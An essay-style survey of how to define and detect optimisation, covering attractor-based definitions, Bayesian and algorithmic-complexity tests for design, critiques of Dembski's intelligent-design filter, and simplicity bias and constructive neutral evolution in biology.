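A deeper reason the choice can't be avoided is that, in classical physics, two different states of a closed system never lead to exactly the same later state. When the ball stops at the bottom of the valley, its energy has gone into the ground and the air as heat, and we could still tell from a complete description of all the atoms whether it rolled from the left or the right. Many starting states lead to few final ones only because we describe the ball and ignore the heat. Ignoring the heat seems reasonable, but it is our choice, just as the baseline is.

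Another objection to the definition involves adding a large black hole to the middle of a galaxy. Gas and stars that come too close fall in from many different starting positions and don't come out. Flint's definition suggests that the part of the galaxy close enough to fall in is optimising for a big black hole in the middle, for the same reason that the ball and its valley count as an optimising system. Only retargetability clearly separates this case from the robot, since no tiny change to a black hole would make it bring about a different outcome. But Flint uses retargetability to compare optimising systems and doesn't require it of them.

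The target set is a problem when there is no best state to reach. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster at any speed. Flint notices this with the bank balance, which has no upper limit, and says that the target there is a continuous gradient. But a gradient is an ordering, not a set. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, objects in a LessWrong review of the essay that a system either reaches a set or doesn't, while Yudkowsky's improbability comes in degrees. One could instead rank the states as Yudkowsky does and ask whether the system keeps moving up the ranking when disturbed. This would solve the problem of the traveller, but not that of choosing a configuration space.

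The definition also requires a process that takes time. A program can find the lowest point of x² − 6x without searching, by solving algebraically for the point where the slope is zero, x = 3. If we overwrite its working halfway through, it can't recover and gives a wrong answer. It solves the same sort of problem as the program for the square root of two, more directly but far less robustly. Judged only by how it behaves when disturbed, it isn't an optimising system, though anyone who read the code would probably say that it optimises.

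### Every attractor, or only the right machinery?

Flint acknowledges that the target set is close to what mathematicians call an *attractor*, a state or set of states to which a system tends to return. Kosoy says that the definition is just that of an attractor, and that the clause about disturbances adds nothing because a system still inside its basin after a disturbance will return anyway. This seems right when the disturbance changes only the system's state, but it doesn't cover changes to the rules by which the system moves, such as a cut wire in the robot.

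If optimising systems are just systems with attractors, they include balls in valleys and cooling metal bars, which most people find hard to accept. *Defining optimization*, a page by Alex Altair's research group Dovetail, accepts this conclusion. The group agrees that people care about optimisation because it seems surprising or impressive, and that a very simple system with an attractor is neither, but it still counts such systems as optimisers and treats agents as the more interesting class among them. It does not count a capped bottle sitting still. It doesn't regard targets invented afterwards as a serious problem, but says a good definition must make clear why.

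Filan would rather define optimisation by a system's internal workings. He calls gradient ascent, a method that climbs towards higher values, an optimisation algorithm because he can see that every step improves the result a little. With such a definition, one could decide whether a system optimises by inspecting it instead of running it, which is valuable if running it might be dangerous. The ball would presumably not count as an optimiser, because nothing in it compares one position with another. But Filan has since written that, as far as he knows, nobody has found a definition of this kind that avoids his own counterexamples.

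Kosoy holds one of the intermediate positions and wants to add learning as a requirement. On this view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without this requirement, a list of the risks from optimisation would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for quite different remedies.

According to *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen also equates being goal-directed with converging on an attractor, but only for systems that a flow of energy keeps far from equilibrium. This condition excludes a ball in a bowl and includes animals. Cool and colleagues doubt that energy is the right criterion because of their observations in Lenia, a computer simulation in which each cell of a grid takes a value between 0 and 1 and updates it from the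 values around it. Some patterns in Lenia keep their shape while gliding across the grid, although nothing in the simulation corresponds to energy.

They released four of these patterns in ten environments, facing in each of 360 directions. Each environment contained blank regions that gave the cells no information and could destroy a pattern that ran into them. Three of the four patterns tended to turn away, although nobody had designed them to. Cool and colleagues explain this with attractors. A damaged pattern returns to its old shape but not necessarily to its old heading, so it often recovers facing a different way. The fourth pattern could turn in the same way, but its front was so fragile that it usually died before it could turn.

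Cool and colleagues chose these patterns from a catalogue because they were stable and moved, not because they dodged anything. They add that the patterns just happen to turn away from the blank region and could have turned towards it. The turning looks like the behaviour of something that wants to avoid danger, and an observer would probably call it optimised. But if "non-optimised" means not selected for this particular effect, the dodging is non-optimised, even though the shape of each pattern is an attractor. I think this counts against using energy to draw the line, and against trying to infer what something is for from attractors alone.

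The attractor view is easier to apply to a found object, since the process that made the object and its machinery are usually gone. But it loses much of the contrast between optimised and non-optimised things. A river bed turns angular rocks of many shapes into round pebbles, and if we chip one, further tumbling will round it off again. On this view the river is therefore an optimising system for roundness, and Paley's stone may be a product of optimisation just as his watch is. Anyone who counts every attractor as optimisation can still distinguish the watch from the stone, but has to do so in other terms, for instance by saying that something selected the watch's parts for what they do.

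### Only for a time

Dovetail raises one more difficulty, which affects every definition that relies on a system reaching a target and staying there. A system is *ergodic* if in the long run it passes through all its possible states, spending time in each region in proportion to that region's size. For example, if twenty gas molecules in a box are each equally likely to be in either half, all twenty will be in the left half about one millionth of the time. This is true even if somebody put them all there at the start, because they spread out, and over a long enough period their starting position makes no difference.

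The laws governing physical systems are often ergodic, so in one sense no target set is ever permanent. Flint reaches a similar conclusion from the second law of thermodynamics. If we seal the builders of a house in a chamber with their food, fuel and bricks, they will finish the house and repair it when we knock down a wall. But the fuel will eventually run out, and after a very long time the chamber will contain nothing but mixed gas.

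Flint doesn't think it is a serious problem that optimising systems eventually break down, because we call a thermostat a temperature regulator without adding that it will one day fall apart. We can allow for the breakdown by assuming that something outside the system keeps supplying power, or by saying that the system optimises up to some time T. Dovetail likewise suggests that optimisation may be a temporary property of the path a system takes.

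With a time limit, the definition works for most practical purposes, but what counts as non-optimised can depend on the limit. A river may turn broken rock into round pebbles over a few thousand years, but over a much longer period it grinds them into sand.

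## When improbable structure favours an optimisation process

Any outcome is the best possible one under some ordering. Suppose twenty coin tosses give HTTHHTHTTTHHTHHHTHTT. If we rank all possible sequences by how closely they match this one, it ranks first and scores 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, against a fair coin. Twenty heads in a row also score 20 bits if more heads are better. The exact resting place of a ball can even get an infinite score, because position is continuous and any exact position has a baseline probability of zero. So a high score doesn't by itself show that anything was optimising. Yet almost anyone would conclude that something was wrong with the coin after seeing twenty heads in a row, while almost nobody would after seeing the irregular sequence.

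Alex Altair of Dovetail takes up this puzzle in a second unfinished *Draft*, about detecting optimisation. Altair thinks it is virtually the same as an old problem in probability theory, and solves it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. For two rival hypotheses, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (likelihood of the first ÷ likelihood of the second)

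where the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Altair can't remember ever seeing an unfair coin in real life, so the hypothesis that this coin always lands heads should start with a low probability, or *prior*. Say it is one in a thousand, and that the coin is otherwise fair. An always-heads coin is certain to give twenty heads, while a fair coin does so once in 1,048,576 attempts:

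(1/1,000 × 1) ÷ (999/1,000 × 1/1,048,576) ≈ 1,050

The odds move from about 1,000 to 1 against the always-heads coin to about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Someone who started with a prior of one in a million would now be roughly undecided, but ten more heads, each doubling the odds, would make them just as confident.

The irregular sequence also has a rival explanation, a device that always produces exactly that sequence. But we can imagine one such device for each of the 1,048,576 sequences, and before the tosses nobody had a reason to expect this one. If we divide a prior probability of one in a thousand equally among the devices, each gets about one in a billion. The sequence is about a million times more probable under the device that fits than under the fair coin, but that device's share of the prior is small enough to cancel the advantage exactly. The odds stay at 999 to 1 in favour of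 the fair coin. Similarly, a mason who wanted precisely the shape of the stone on Paley's heath would account for it perfectly, but only because we chose the mason's wishes after seeing the stone.

Altair applies this reasoning to any system that ends up in a special-looking state. Most things happen without an optimiser, so chance has the higher prior probability, but an optimiser is much more likely to produce such a state. We need some idea of how the system normally behaves, since someone who didn't know how tossed coins behave would have no reason to be surprised by twenty heads. We also need a better account of "special-looking" than intuition.

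### Short descriptions

Altair proposes using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Devine (2018) applies this measure to 200 coin tosses in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design*. A program for an irregular sequence has to contain the whole sequence, so it takes about 200 bits. A program for 200 heads needs only a loop, a symbol for heads and the number 200, which take a little over 8 bits, excluding the instructions that every program needs. Mathematicians call the difference of about 192 bits the *deficiency in randomness*.

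Hardly any sequences allow such a saving, because there are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits and each program outputs at most one sequence. So of the 2^n possible sequences of n tosses, fewer than 1 in 2^m have a program more than m bits shorter than the sequence itself. The probability that a fair coin gives something as compressible as 200 heads is therefore at most about 1 in 2^191. The invented target was not rare in this way, because anyone can find an ordering that puts a given irregular sequence at the top.

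Altair combines this with Bayes' theorem by treating every program as a hypothesis and giving shorter programs higher priors. If each extra bit halves the prior, a program that prints 200 heads has a much higher prior than one that contains an irregular sequence in full. The method also covers patterns nobody would notice unaided. The binary digits of pi look like a record of fair coin flips, but once someone points out the match, we stop believing that a coin produced them.

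Altair would also like to show that this deals with every computable ordering at once, so that optimising for any of them lowers the complexity of the result. The draft contains only a reminder to write that section, but there is a short argument for the claim, at least if the baseline treats all n-bit sequences as equally likely. An outcome that scores m bits is among the best 1 in 2^m of the 2^n sequences. We can specify it by describing the ordering and then giving its rank among these, and the rank takes n − m bits. The outcome can therefore be compressed by about m bits, minus the length of the description of the ordering.

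For example, if more heads are better, 180 heads in 200 tosses score about 109 bits. Stating "more heads are better" takes only a few bits, so most of the 109 remain after we subtract them. If the ordering is "closeness to this exact sequence", a perfect match scores 200 bits, but stating the ordering also takes about 200 bits, so nothing remains. We can therefore let people invent targets after the event, as long as we subtract the length of the description from the score.

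Altair gives a reason to expect real optimisers to have targets with short descriptions. If a process contains a representation of its ordering and is only a small part of the system it optimises, the representation has to be much smaller than a full description of the system. This seems right for a shepherd or a chess program. The argument doesn't apply to natural selection, which contains no representation of any ordering, although the ordering "leaves more descendants" also has a short description.

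A short description of a sequence is good evidence of order, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the sequence is random, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every sequence. A well-encrypted message, for example, would look like coin tosses to anyone without the key.

The length of a description also depends on the language. Altair expects humans and aliens to be struck by the same states, but a language with a one-letter word for our irregular sequence would make it as simple as twenty heads. Scorzato (2016) gives a similar example in a discussion of pseudoscience. An imaginary Professor Furbetto adds some absurd assumptions to Einstein's theory of gravity, lets the symbol Ξ stand for all the equations, and claims that his theory, Ξ = 0, is the simplest possible. Scorzato answers that a theory must use quantities we can measure to within some margin of error,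 and that Ξ isn't one because neighbouring values of it can stand for completely different physical states.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it, but switching from one general-purpose language to another adds at most the length of a translation program. This hardly matters for a long enough sequence, but it can easily exceed the 20 bits needed to record twenty coin tosses. For short sequences, we therefore have to choose the language before we look at the result.

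A state can have a very short description even if nothing optimised it, because a simple law can produce compressible states. To describe a salt crystal, we give the positions of a few atoms and then say how far apart and in which directions to repeat them. Scattering the same atoms at random would almost never produce the crystal, and it is far more compressible than a watch. But the atoms pack this way because of the forces between them. Compressibility rules out a uniformly random arrangement, but it doesn't rule out a law of nature, which is itself a short program.

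### Dembski's filter

The American mathematician and philosopher William Dembski put forward a procedure for dealing with law and chance in turn. He is one of the best-known advocates of *intelligent design*, the view that some features of organisms are evidence of an intelligent agent. As Devine describes the procedure, often called the explanatory filter, it has three steps:

1. If the regularity of natural law can explain the event, accept that explanation.
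2. If not, find out whether the event fits a pattern that we can specify independently of it, and how probable it was by chance. If there is no such pattern, or the probability is not low, put the event down to chance.
3. If the event is specified and its probability is low, conclude that it was designed.

Dembski explains specification with an archer. Hitting a bull's-eye is evidence of good aim only if the archer didn't paint it around the arrow afterwards. Dembski addresses this invented-target problem with two conditions. The information we use to describe the pattern must not change the probability of the event under the chance hypothesis, and we must be able to work out the pattern from that information with limited effort. "All heads" easily meets both conditions, but nobody could work out our irregular sequence without looking at the result.

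The filter also allows for the number of attempts, since most lotteries have a winner even though each ticket is unlikely to win. Devine imagines that each of the 100 billion people who have ever lived spent 70 years tossing a coin every second. That makes about 2^67 tosses, or 2^60 separate runs of 200, while each run has 2^200 possible results. A run of 200 heads would still almost certainly never have come up. Dembski counts a probability as low if the event would have less than an even chance of happening at least once in all the available attempts. Devine points out that this is far too generous when there are few attempts, because an event with a probability of 40% would count as improbable if there were only one.

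Dembski's favourite example is Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey election official who was supposed to decide by lot which party came first on the ballot paper. Caputo was a Democrat, and the Democrats came first in 40 elections out of 41. With fair draws, the chance of their coming first at least 40 times is about 1 in 50 billion. No law of nature puts Democrats first, and anybody could have named the pattern beforehand, so the filter classifies the result as design, as most people would.

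Dembski calls the property that reveals design *specified complexity*. The original version measures it as the improbability of the specified event by chance, in bits. "Complexity" here means improbability, so 200 coin tosses that all land heads count as highly complex, although their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Devine complains that Dembski isn't consistent about this, and that the score doesn't separate degrees of order. Two hundred heads and a particular sequence of 180 heads and 20 tails both score 200 bits, although their shortest descriptions take about 8 and 94 bits. The second complaint seems to depend on scoring the exact sequence. If the specified event is "at least 180 heads", the score falls to about 109 bits.

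In 2005 Dembski published a new formula, which puts a price on the pattern as well:

χ = −log₂ [10^120 × φ(T) × P(T|H)]

P(T|H) is the probability of the pattern T under the chance hypothesis H. φ(T) is the number of patterns at least as easy to describe as T, and 10^120 is an estimate of the largest number of elementary operations that the observable universe could have carried out so far. If χ is greater than 1, Dembski concludes that the pattern was designed. He describes the flagellum, the rotating tail with which some bacteria swim, as a "bidirectional rotary motor-driven propeller". This description uses four concepts. If there are 100,000 concepts to choose from, at most 10^20 descriptions are equally short. The flagellum therefore counts as designed if its probability under H is below about 1 in 2 × 10^140.

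Counting the simpler patterns improves on a vague limit on effort, and works much like penalising a pattern for the length of its description in bits. The allowance for opportunities is also much stricter. Two hundred heads no longer qualify, because 10^120 opportunities correspond to about 399 bits (though Dembski permits a smaller number where the context justifies it). But like the old formula, this one needs a value for P(T|H), and the whole argument depends on what we include in H.

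### Ruling out law too early

Devine mainly criticises the order of the filter's steps. The filter rules out natural law first, then compares only design and chance. Since few things in nature are purely random, the result is nearly always design.

Lodestone, a naturally magnetic mineral, shows how the procedure can go wrong. Below a certain temperature, its atoms line up magnetically because of how they affect one another. A handful contains something like 10^23 of these atoms, and for them to line up by chance would be like tossing 10^23 heads in a row, which would never happen in the lifetime of the universe. Someone who didn't know the law behind the alignment would rule out a law at the first step. The calculation at the next step would then make design look overwhelmingly probable, and no later step would reveal the mistake.

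According to Devine, Dembski went wrong with the flagellum by setting natural processes aside and then calculating the probability that its parts would come together at random. No biologist thinks the flagellum arose that way. Random typing would practically never produce Dawkins's weasel sentence, but copying with selection soon does. We learn very little about how a structure arose from a probability that leaves out the most likely route to it.

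Dembski's later formula avoids this problem in principle, because he says that H should take Darwinian and other material mechanisms into account. The order in which one considers law and chance would then no longer matter. But nobody knows how to calculate the probability of a flagellum on that basis, because we would need to know which simpler structures its ancestors had, what those structures did and how often the relevant mutations occurred.

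Devine proposes to test for chance first, by measuring how far we can compress a description of the object. If the result rules out chance, the next step is to check whether the system had access to a source of order, such as sunlight, that natural processes could have used. We would need to consider design only if it didn't. Devine uses the same point against Dembski's "law of conservation of information", under which natural processes can't increase this kind of information. Devine argues that this law restates the second law of thermodynamics and holds only for a closed system, which the Earth is not.

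The new order is better, but access to sunlight is a very weak requirement. A heap of brass can meet it, yet we don't expect the brass to become a watch. A source of order makes a natural explanation possible, but not necessarily likely. Devine also wants scientists to refuse any discussion of design that doesn't use the compression test. That seems too strict, because the test only rules out chance and can't help us choose between natural law and design, which Devine considers the real contest.

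### Evidence needs a rival

The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks there is a more basic problem than the order of the steps. In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, he argues that a theory isn't probably false just because it made something that happened very improbable. If a theory implies that something won't happen and it does, the theory is false, but Sober argues that this rule has no weaker version for probabilities. The chance of drawing the seven of hearts from a normal pack is 1 in 52, but someone who draws it has no reason to doubt that the pack is normal.

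Making the probability smaller doesn't help. Sober imagines 3,800 spins of an American roulette wheel in which double zero comes up exactly 100 times. A fair wheel should give double zero once in 38 spins on average, so 100 is exactly the expected number. Yet the probability of getting that exact sequence of results from a fair wheel is less than 1 in 10^200, far below Dembski's threshold. Dembski would presumably reply, correctly, that nobody specified the sequence in advance.

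Sober has another example that specification doesn't take care of, which he borrows from the statistician Richard Royall. A valet brings one of two urns, and we want to know whether it is the one in which 2% of the balls are white. We draw a ball and it is white. That was improbable if this is the right urn, and we could have named "white" beforehand. But in the other urn only 0.0001% of the balls are white, so the draw is strong evidence *for* the hypothesis that made it improbable. On Sober's view, an observation is evidence for a hypothesis only in comparison with another hypothesis. This is the *law of likelihood*:

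Evidence E favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ if and only if P(E|H₁) > P(E|H₂)

Drawing a white ball favours the first urn because it is 20,000 times more probable with that urn than with the second, however small the two probabilities are. This ratio is the part of Bayes' theorem that is left when we take away the priors, so it doesn't tell us which hypothesis is more probable overall.

Opponents of intelligent design sometimes make the same mistake. Sober quotes Richard Dawkins, who held that we can reject any theory of the origin of life that makes life's appearance on Earth less probable than 1 in 100 billion billion, roughly the number of planets in the universe. But such a theory might still be the best one available, and we can't tell until we know how probable its rivals make life's appearance.

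Dawes, in *What is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, distinguishes three ways to argue from specified complexity to a designer: eliminating the alternatives, generalising from known cases, and inferring design as the best explanation. Dembski's filter is an argument of the first kind, and so is most of the work of the biochemist Michael Behe. Behe argues that some systems are *irreducibly complex*, meaning that they don't work until all their parts are in place. Blood clotting is one of his examples. He argues that natural selection could not have built up the clotting process by small improvements, because a tenth of it would be useless.

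Sober objects that Behe switches, sometimes on a single page, between claiming that natural selection can't produce irreducibly complex systems and claiming that it probably wouldn't. The first claim would refute evolutionary theory if it were true. But the theory doesn't require every step to be an improvement, with 10% of a wing better than 9%. Random drift can also carry a population through a step that brings no advantage. Sober claims only that this is possible, not that it is likely. Behe is left with the claim that such systems are improbable, and improbability alone is evidence neither against evolution nor for design.

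### What would a designer have made?

The design argument looks better in Sober's terms. A watch is much more probable if a watchmaker was at work than if metal fell together at random, so the watch favours the watchmaker, even though many watchmakers never make one quite like it. Caputo's ballots favour cheating over fair draws in the same way. To argue like this about an eye, someone has to show that the eye is more probable given a designer than given the rival explanation.

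Sober's main objection is that the first of these probabilities has no definite value. We know what Caputo wanted because we know which party he belonged to. If he had secretly been a Republican, the same ballots would have been poor evidence of cheating. We also know roughly what watchmakers want and what they can do with brass. But nobody has independent knowledge of what a designer of living things would have wanted or been able to do. Such a designer might have preferred animals without eyes, or given them quite different eyes. Sober says that Behe and his allies argue at length that complex organs are improbable under evolution, without addressing how probable they are under design.

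If we assume that the designer wanted to make exactly this eye, including its blind spot, and was able to do so, the eye becomes certain and no rival hypothesis can have a higher likelihood. But we have then chosen the target after seeing the result, as we did with the device that always gives our irregular sequence, and this more specific hypothesis has a lower prior probability.

Sober holds critics of design to the same standard. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that a sensible designer would not have made the panda's "thumb", a clumsy extension of a wrist bone. Sober thinks Gould is no more entitled than Paley to assume what the designer would have wanted.

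The philosopher Lydia McGrew has replied that we don't always need to know a particular designer's aims and abilities, because we can rely on how often agents we know about make things of a certain kind. People constantly make devices whose parts have to fit together, for all sorts of purposes, and this frequency gives us a rough likelihood even if we don't know who made the thing in front of us or why. Archaeologists do something similar when they identify a tool from a culture they know nothing else about.

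This is a good reply for tools. It is less convincing for eyes, because the agents we know about are people and some other animals, and none of them has ever made a working eye from raw materials. We have to decide whether an eye belongs with devices whose parts fit together, which people make every day, or with living organs that grow from a single cell, which they don't. We also have to assume that the unknown designer resembles the known ones, and Sober wanted evidence for that sort of assumption. Even with a good estimate of how probable an eye is under design, we would still need to compare it with the probability under natural selection. An eye may well be far more probable under design than under chance, and still no more probable than under natural selection.

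Natural selection is in a better position here because we know what it favours, which is whatever helped ancestors to reproduce in their surroundings. It is also limited to small heritable changes and has no foresight. Nobody can calculate the probability that such a process would produce a vertebrate eye, but we have reasons independent of the eye to expect organs that are useful to their owners, along with leftovers and awkward compromises.

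In *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2011), Maarten Boudry and Bert Leuridan argue that Sober is too strict about which extra assumptions one may add to a hypothesis before testing it, and that his rule would also forbid everyday reasoning that is plainly valid. For example, someone who finds a tall stack of flat stones on a beach may conclude that a person built it, with no idea who that person was or what they wanted. Boudry and Leuridan think the design argument can be tested and that it fails, because it conflicts with the evidence and does badly on *unification*, the ability of a theory to explain many different facts with few assumptions. They therefore think Sober is wrong to dismiss arguments from imperfect organs such as the panda's thumb.

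The eye's blind spot, the wings of flightless birds and the resemblance between a bat's wing and a human hand all make sense if organisms descend from common ancestors and selection can only modify what is already there. Positing a designer can also explain each of them, but perhaps only by assuming a separate intention for each.

In Bayesian terms, the two diagnoses are closer than they sound. If we leave the designer's aims vague, the hypothesis allows so many possible organisms that we can't say how probable it makes the ones we see, which is Sober's complaint. Filling in the aims one organ at a time raises the likelihoods, but it also lengthens the description and lowers the prior, which is a loss of unification. Boudry and Leuridan seem right that we may try out assumptions about a maker and see what follows from them, since archaeologists could hardly work otherwise. But Sober's point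 still holds for anyone who won't commit to any such assumptions.

### Evolved or engineered

Much of this debate is about whether there was a designer, but Yampolskiy proposes a test that takes designers for granted. Scientists would receive 50 organisms that evolved and 50 that genetic engineers made, and would sort them by examining each organism on its own, without any historical record. He imagines doing this on another planet with alien scientists, so that nobody can rely on what they know about life on Earth. The usual argument that evolution is the simpler explanation, because a designer would also need explaining, doesn't apply here. The engineers are known to exist, and each organism is equally likely to have come from either source.

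With equal priors, which process is more probable depends only on the likelihoods. Yampolskiy claims that the problem has no general solution if we put no limit on the computing resources of the processes that might have produced the organisms. That condition is important because an evolutionary search with unlimited time might eventually arrive at anything an engineer could write down. But even if two processes can both produce a thing, they needn't be equally likely to produce it. For example, fair draws can put the Democrats first 40 times out of 41, but draws rigged in their favour are much more likely to do so.

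Yampolskiy lists some signs of engineering that follow from the limits of natural evolution. Natural evolution is slow, so a complex organism that appeared in a short time would point to an engineer. He also quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who observed that many computers keep spare copies of their most important programs and regularly check them for errors. Minsky knew of no animal that does the same, and thought that natural selection couldn't produce such a scheme because it would stop mutation and leave the animal's descendants unable to adapt. If he was right, an organism with an untouched master copy of its genome would be strong evidence of an engineer.

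The clearest sign of engineering would be an organ that evolution can't reach. Yampolskiy imagines a useful module surrounded by a "moat" of designs that are worse than having no module at all, so that no series of small changes leads to it. Behe makes a similar claim about blood clotting, but Yampolskiy leaves open whether such organs exist. One reason for doubt is that the human genome has about three billion base pairs, and with so many possible changes there may nearly always be a path around the moat. He therefore challenges synthetic biologists to build an organism with a part that could not have evolved, and to prove it.

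He concludes that if there are no unevolvable parts, every design could have arisen naturally, and nobody can tell the two origins apart. This again assumes that if evolution could produce something, it would be as likely to produce it as an engineer would. Selection might be able to produce an organ that an engineer would be a thousand times more likely to produce, and the organ would then be good evidence for an engineer.

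His claim is stronger when the two processes favour the same trait. He counts an organism as engineered if an intentional agent contributed to it in any way, so the shepherd's woolly sheep are engineered by that definition, unlike those on the hillside. Both flocks started with much the same genes, and the shepherd and the cold winters both favoured heavy fleeces. A single heavy fleece is therefore about equally probable with or without a shepherd, and we couldn't tell from that fleece alone whether there was one.

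## Complex and regular structure without selection for it

A thick fleece evolves because shepherds or cold weather favour it. But some features of living things look like products of selection even though selection may never have favoured them. For example, many proteins bind together into symmetrical clusters, and some molecular machines stop working if they lose any one part. Selection can produce both features, but they can also evolve without being selected for.

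### Why mutation finds simple shapes

Mutations are random in the sense that they happen regardless of whether they would be useful, but they can still produce some forms more often than others. A mutation alters a gene, and the gene affects the organism only through chemistry and growth. If many gene sequences lead to one form and very few lead to another, random mutation will produce the first far more often.

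In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) explain why the favoured forms tend to be simple by imagining monkeys typing at random on keyboards with M keys. A monkey that types 1,000 characters has a one in M^1000 chance of producing 010101... for the full length. If a computer runs what the monkey types as a program, the monkey needs only the 21 characters that mean "print 01 five hundred times", and the chance rises to one in M^21. An irregular string of 1,000 digits has no such short program. Genes are more like the program than the printed digits, because they guide growth rather than list the position of every cell.

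In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) turn this idea into a limit on probabilities. Suppose a fixed rule converts inputs into outputs, and we feed it inputs at random. For many such rules, the probability of getting a particular output x is at most about

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

K̃(x) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of x, usually obtained by compressing a description of it. The constants a and b depend on the rule but not on the output. For RNA molecules 55 units long, a was about 0.32, so adding 10 to the complexity of a folded structure makes its maximum probability about nine times smaller.

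The limit holds because the rule and a code together fully describe any output x. Anyone who knows the rule can run it on every possible input, list the outputs with their probabilities, and give shorter codes to more probable outputs, so that the code for x takes about −log₂ P(x) bits. If x is very probable and the rule is short, this description is short, so x must be simple.

This argument fails if the rule is complicated. Dingle and colleagues multiplied strings of 32 bits by a table of 1,024 randomly chosen +1s and −1s, and turned each result into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. More than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these outputs were no simpler than the rest, because they depended on the details of the table. When the table instead repeated one simple row, shifted one place each time, simple outputs became the most probable. For the argument to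 hold, the rule must also be non-linear and have many outputs and far more inputs than outputs, and its outputs mustn't merely look random, as the digits of pi do.

Even then, the formula gives only a maximum probability for each output. Some simple outputs are also rare, and complex outputs may be common as a group because there are so many of them. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) says that nobody has yet determined which systems have this *simplicity bias*.

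### Symmetrical proteins and folded RNA

Johnston and colleagues looked for the bias in 34,287 protein complexes, groups of protein molecules that bind to one another. They measured each one's complexity by the number of different binding surfaces it needs to assemble. A symmetrical complex needs fewer because it can use the same surfaces repeatedly. Among complexes of six molecules, the most common kinds had few different binding surfaces and were much more symmetrical than a typical possible six-molecule complex.

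Natural selection could also explain this if symmetrical complexes work better. The researchers simulated evolution in a model where symmetry brings no advantage, to separate the two explanations. Strings of bits encode square tiles with sticky edges, the tiles assemble themselves into flat shapes, and mutations flip the bits. Selection favours shapes made of 16 tiles, and all of these shapes are equally fit. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn. Those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that evolved.

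The score depends heavily on the baseline. If we treat all 16-tile shapes as equally likely, a shape this symmetrical scores about 19.6 bits, and we would be almost certain that something had selected for symmetry. If the baseline includes mutation, assembly and selection for size, the same shape scores 1.7 bits. Even a hypothesis that guaranteed a symmetrical shape would then have only about three times the likelihood of one with no selection for symmetry.

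The simulation used flat square tiles, so it doesn't settle the question for proteins. Johnston and colleagues found that complexity and frequency are related in much the same way in the simulation and in real proteins, but they accept that the match is probably so close partly by chance. They still think the evidence strongly favours biased mutation over some undiscovered advantage as the main reason for the symmetry. Their conclusion depends on how well the tiles represent proteins and whether the database represents nature. Symmetrical complexes may, for instance, be easier to crystallise and study.

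The evidence from RNA is more direct, because the researchers could compare natural molecules with random sequences of the same length. They calculated how 40,554 natural RNA sequences, each 30 units long, would fold, and found 17,603 of about three million possible structures. A structure's frequency in nature had a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences. Exact structures hardly ever recur among molecules 100 units long, so the researchers grouped them into broad shapes. The correlation rose to 0.92, though with fewer than twenty shapes to compare. These RNAs have functions in cells, so selection has presumably acted on them, but the shapes it favoured seem to be mostly those that mutation produced most often.

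They also studied a mathematical model of yeast cell division with 60 equations and 156 adjustable parameters. They set the parameters at random to between a quarter and twice their natural values, and recorded how the concentration of one important molecular complex rose and fell. Simple curves were the most common, and yeast's natural curve was both the simplest and the most common of all. This is weaker evidence, because every random setting was fairly close to the natural one. If selection has made cell division resistant to small disturbances, the natural curve would be common in that range anyway.

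It is harder to know whether the bias also affects whole organs. In 2022 Ocklenburg and Mundorf pointed out that asymmetry can be useful in brains. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues agree in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), and say that such questions are difficult because one has to know which forms could have evolved but didn't. They make two testable predictions, that early forms in a lineage should be simpler than later ones, which had more time to reach rare variants, and that random mutations should tend to make structures simpler. They cite mammals' teeth and the leaves of flowering plants as examples.

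*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) finds the same bias in "biomorphs", branching figures that Dawkins designed as a simple model of how bodies develop. It warns that real development will be harder to study than molecules because there is less data. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) extends the formula to mutations that turn one form into another. The probability then depends on how much information it takes to describe the new form given the old one. A complicated tooth may therefore be quite likely to appear if the animal's parents had a similar one, even if it would be very improbable as a first tooth.

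### How parts come to need each other

Simplicity bias doesn't explain why parts come to depend on one another, as they do in Paley's watch and in Behe's example of blood clotting. Stoltzfus (1999), in *On the possibility of constructive neutral evolution*, describes another process that might. A change is *neutral* if it affects reproduction so little that chance decides whether it spreads, and evolution is *constructive* when the number of parts or interactions that an organism needs goes up. Stoltzfus argues that a series of neutral changes can be constructive:

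1. An organism happens to have a capacity it doesn't need, such as a second copy of a gene.
2. Because of this spare capacity, some mutation elsewhere that would have been harmful does no harm.
3. That mutation spreads through the population by chance.
4. The organism can no longer do without the capacity, so natural selection removes any variant that loses it.

*Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the process with a clock. Someone adds an extra gear with its own power supply, and the clock runs just as before. When the central gear later loses its power, the extra gear keeps the clock going. The clock keeps no better time than it did at the start, but removing the extra gear would now stop it.

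In *Irremediable complexity?*, Gray, Lukeš and colleagues (2010) compare the process to a ratchet. The process is hard to reverse because the dependence can usually grow in many more ways than it can disappear. *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis* (2017) likens this to a drunkard's walk, in which going back is possible but unlikely.

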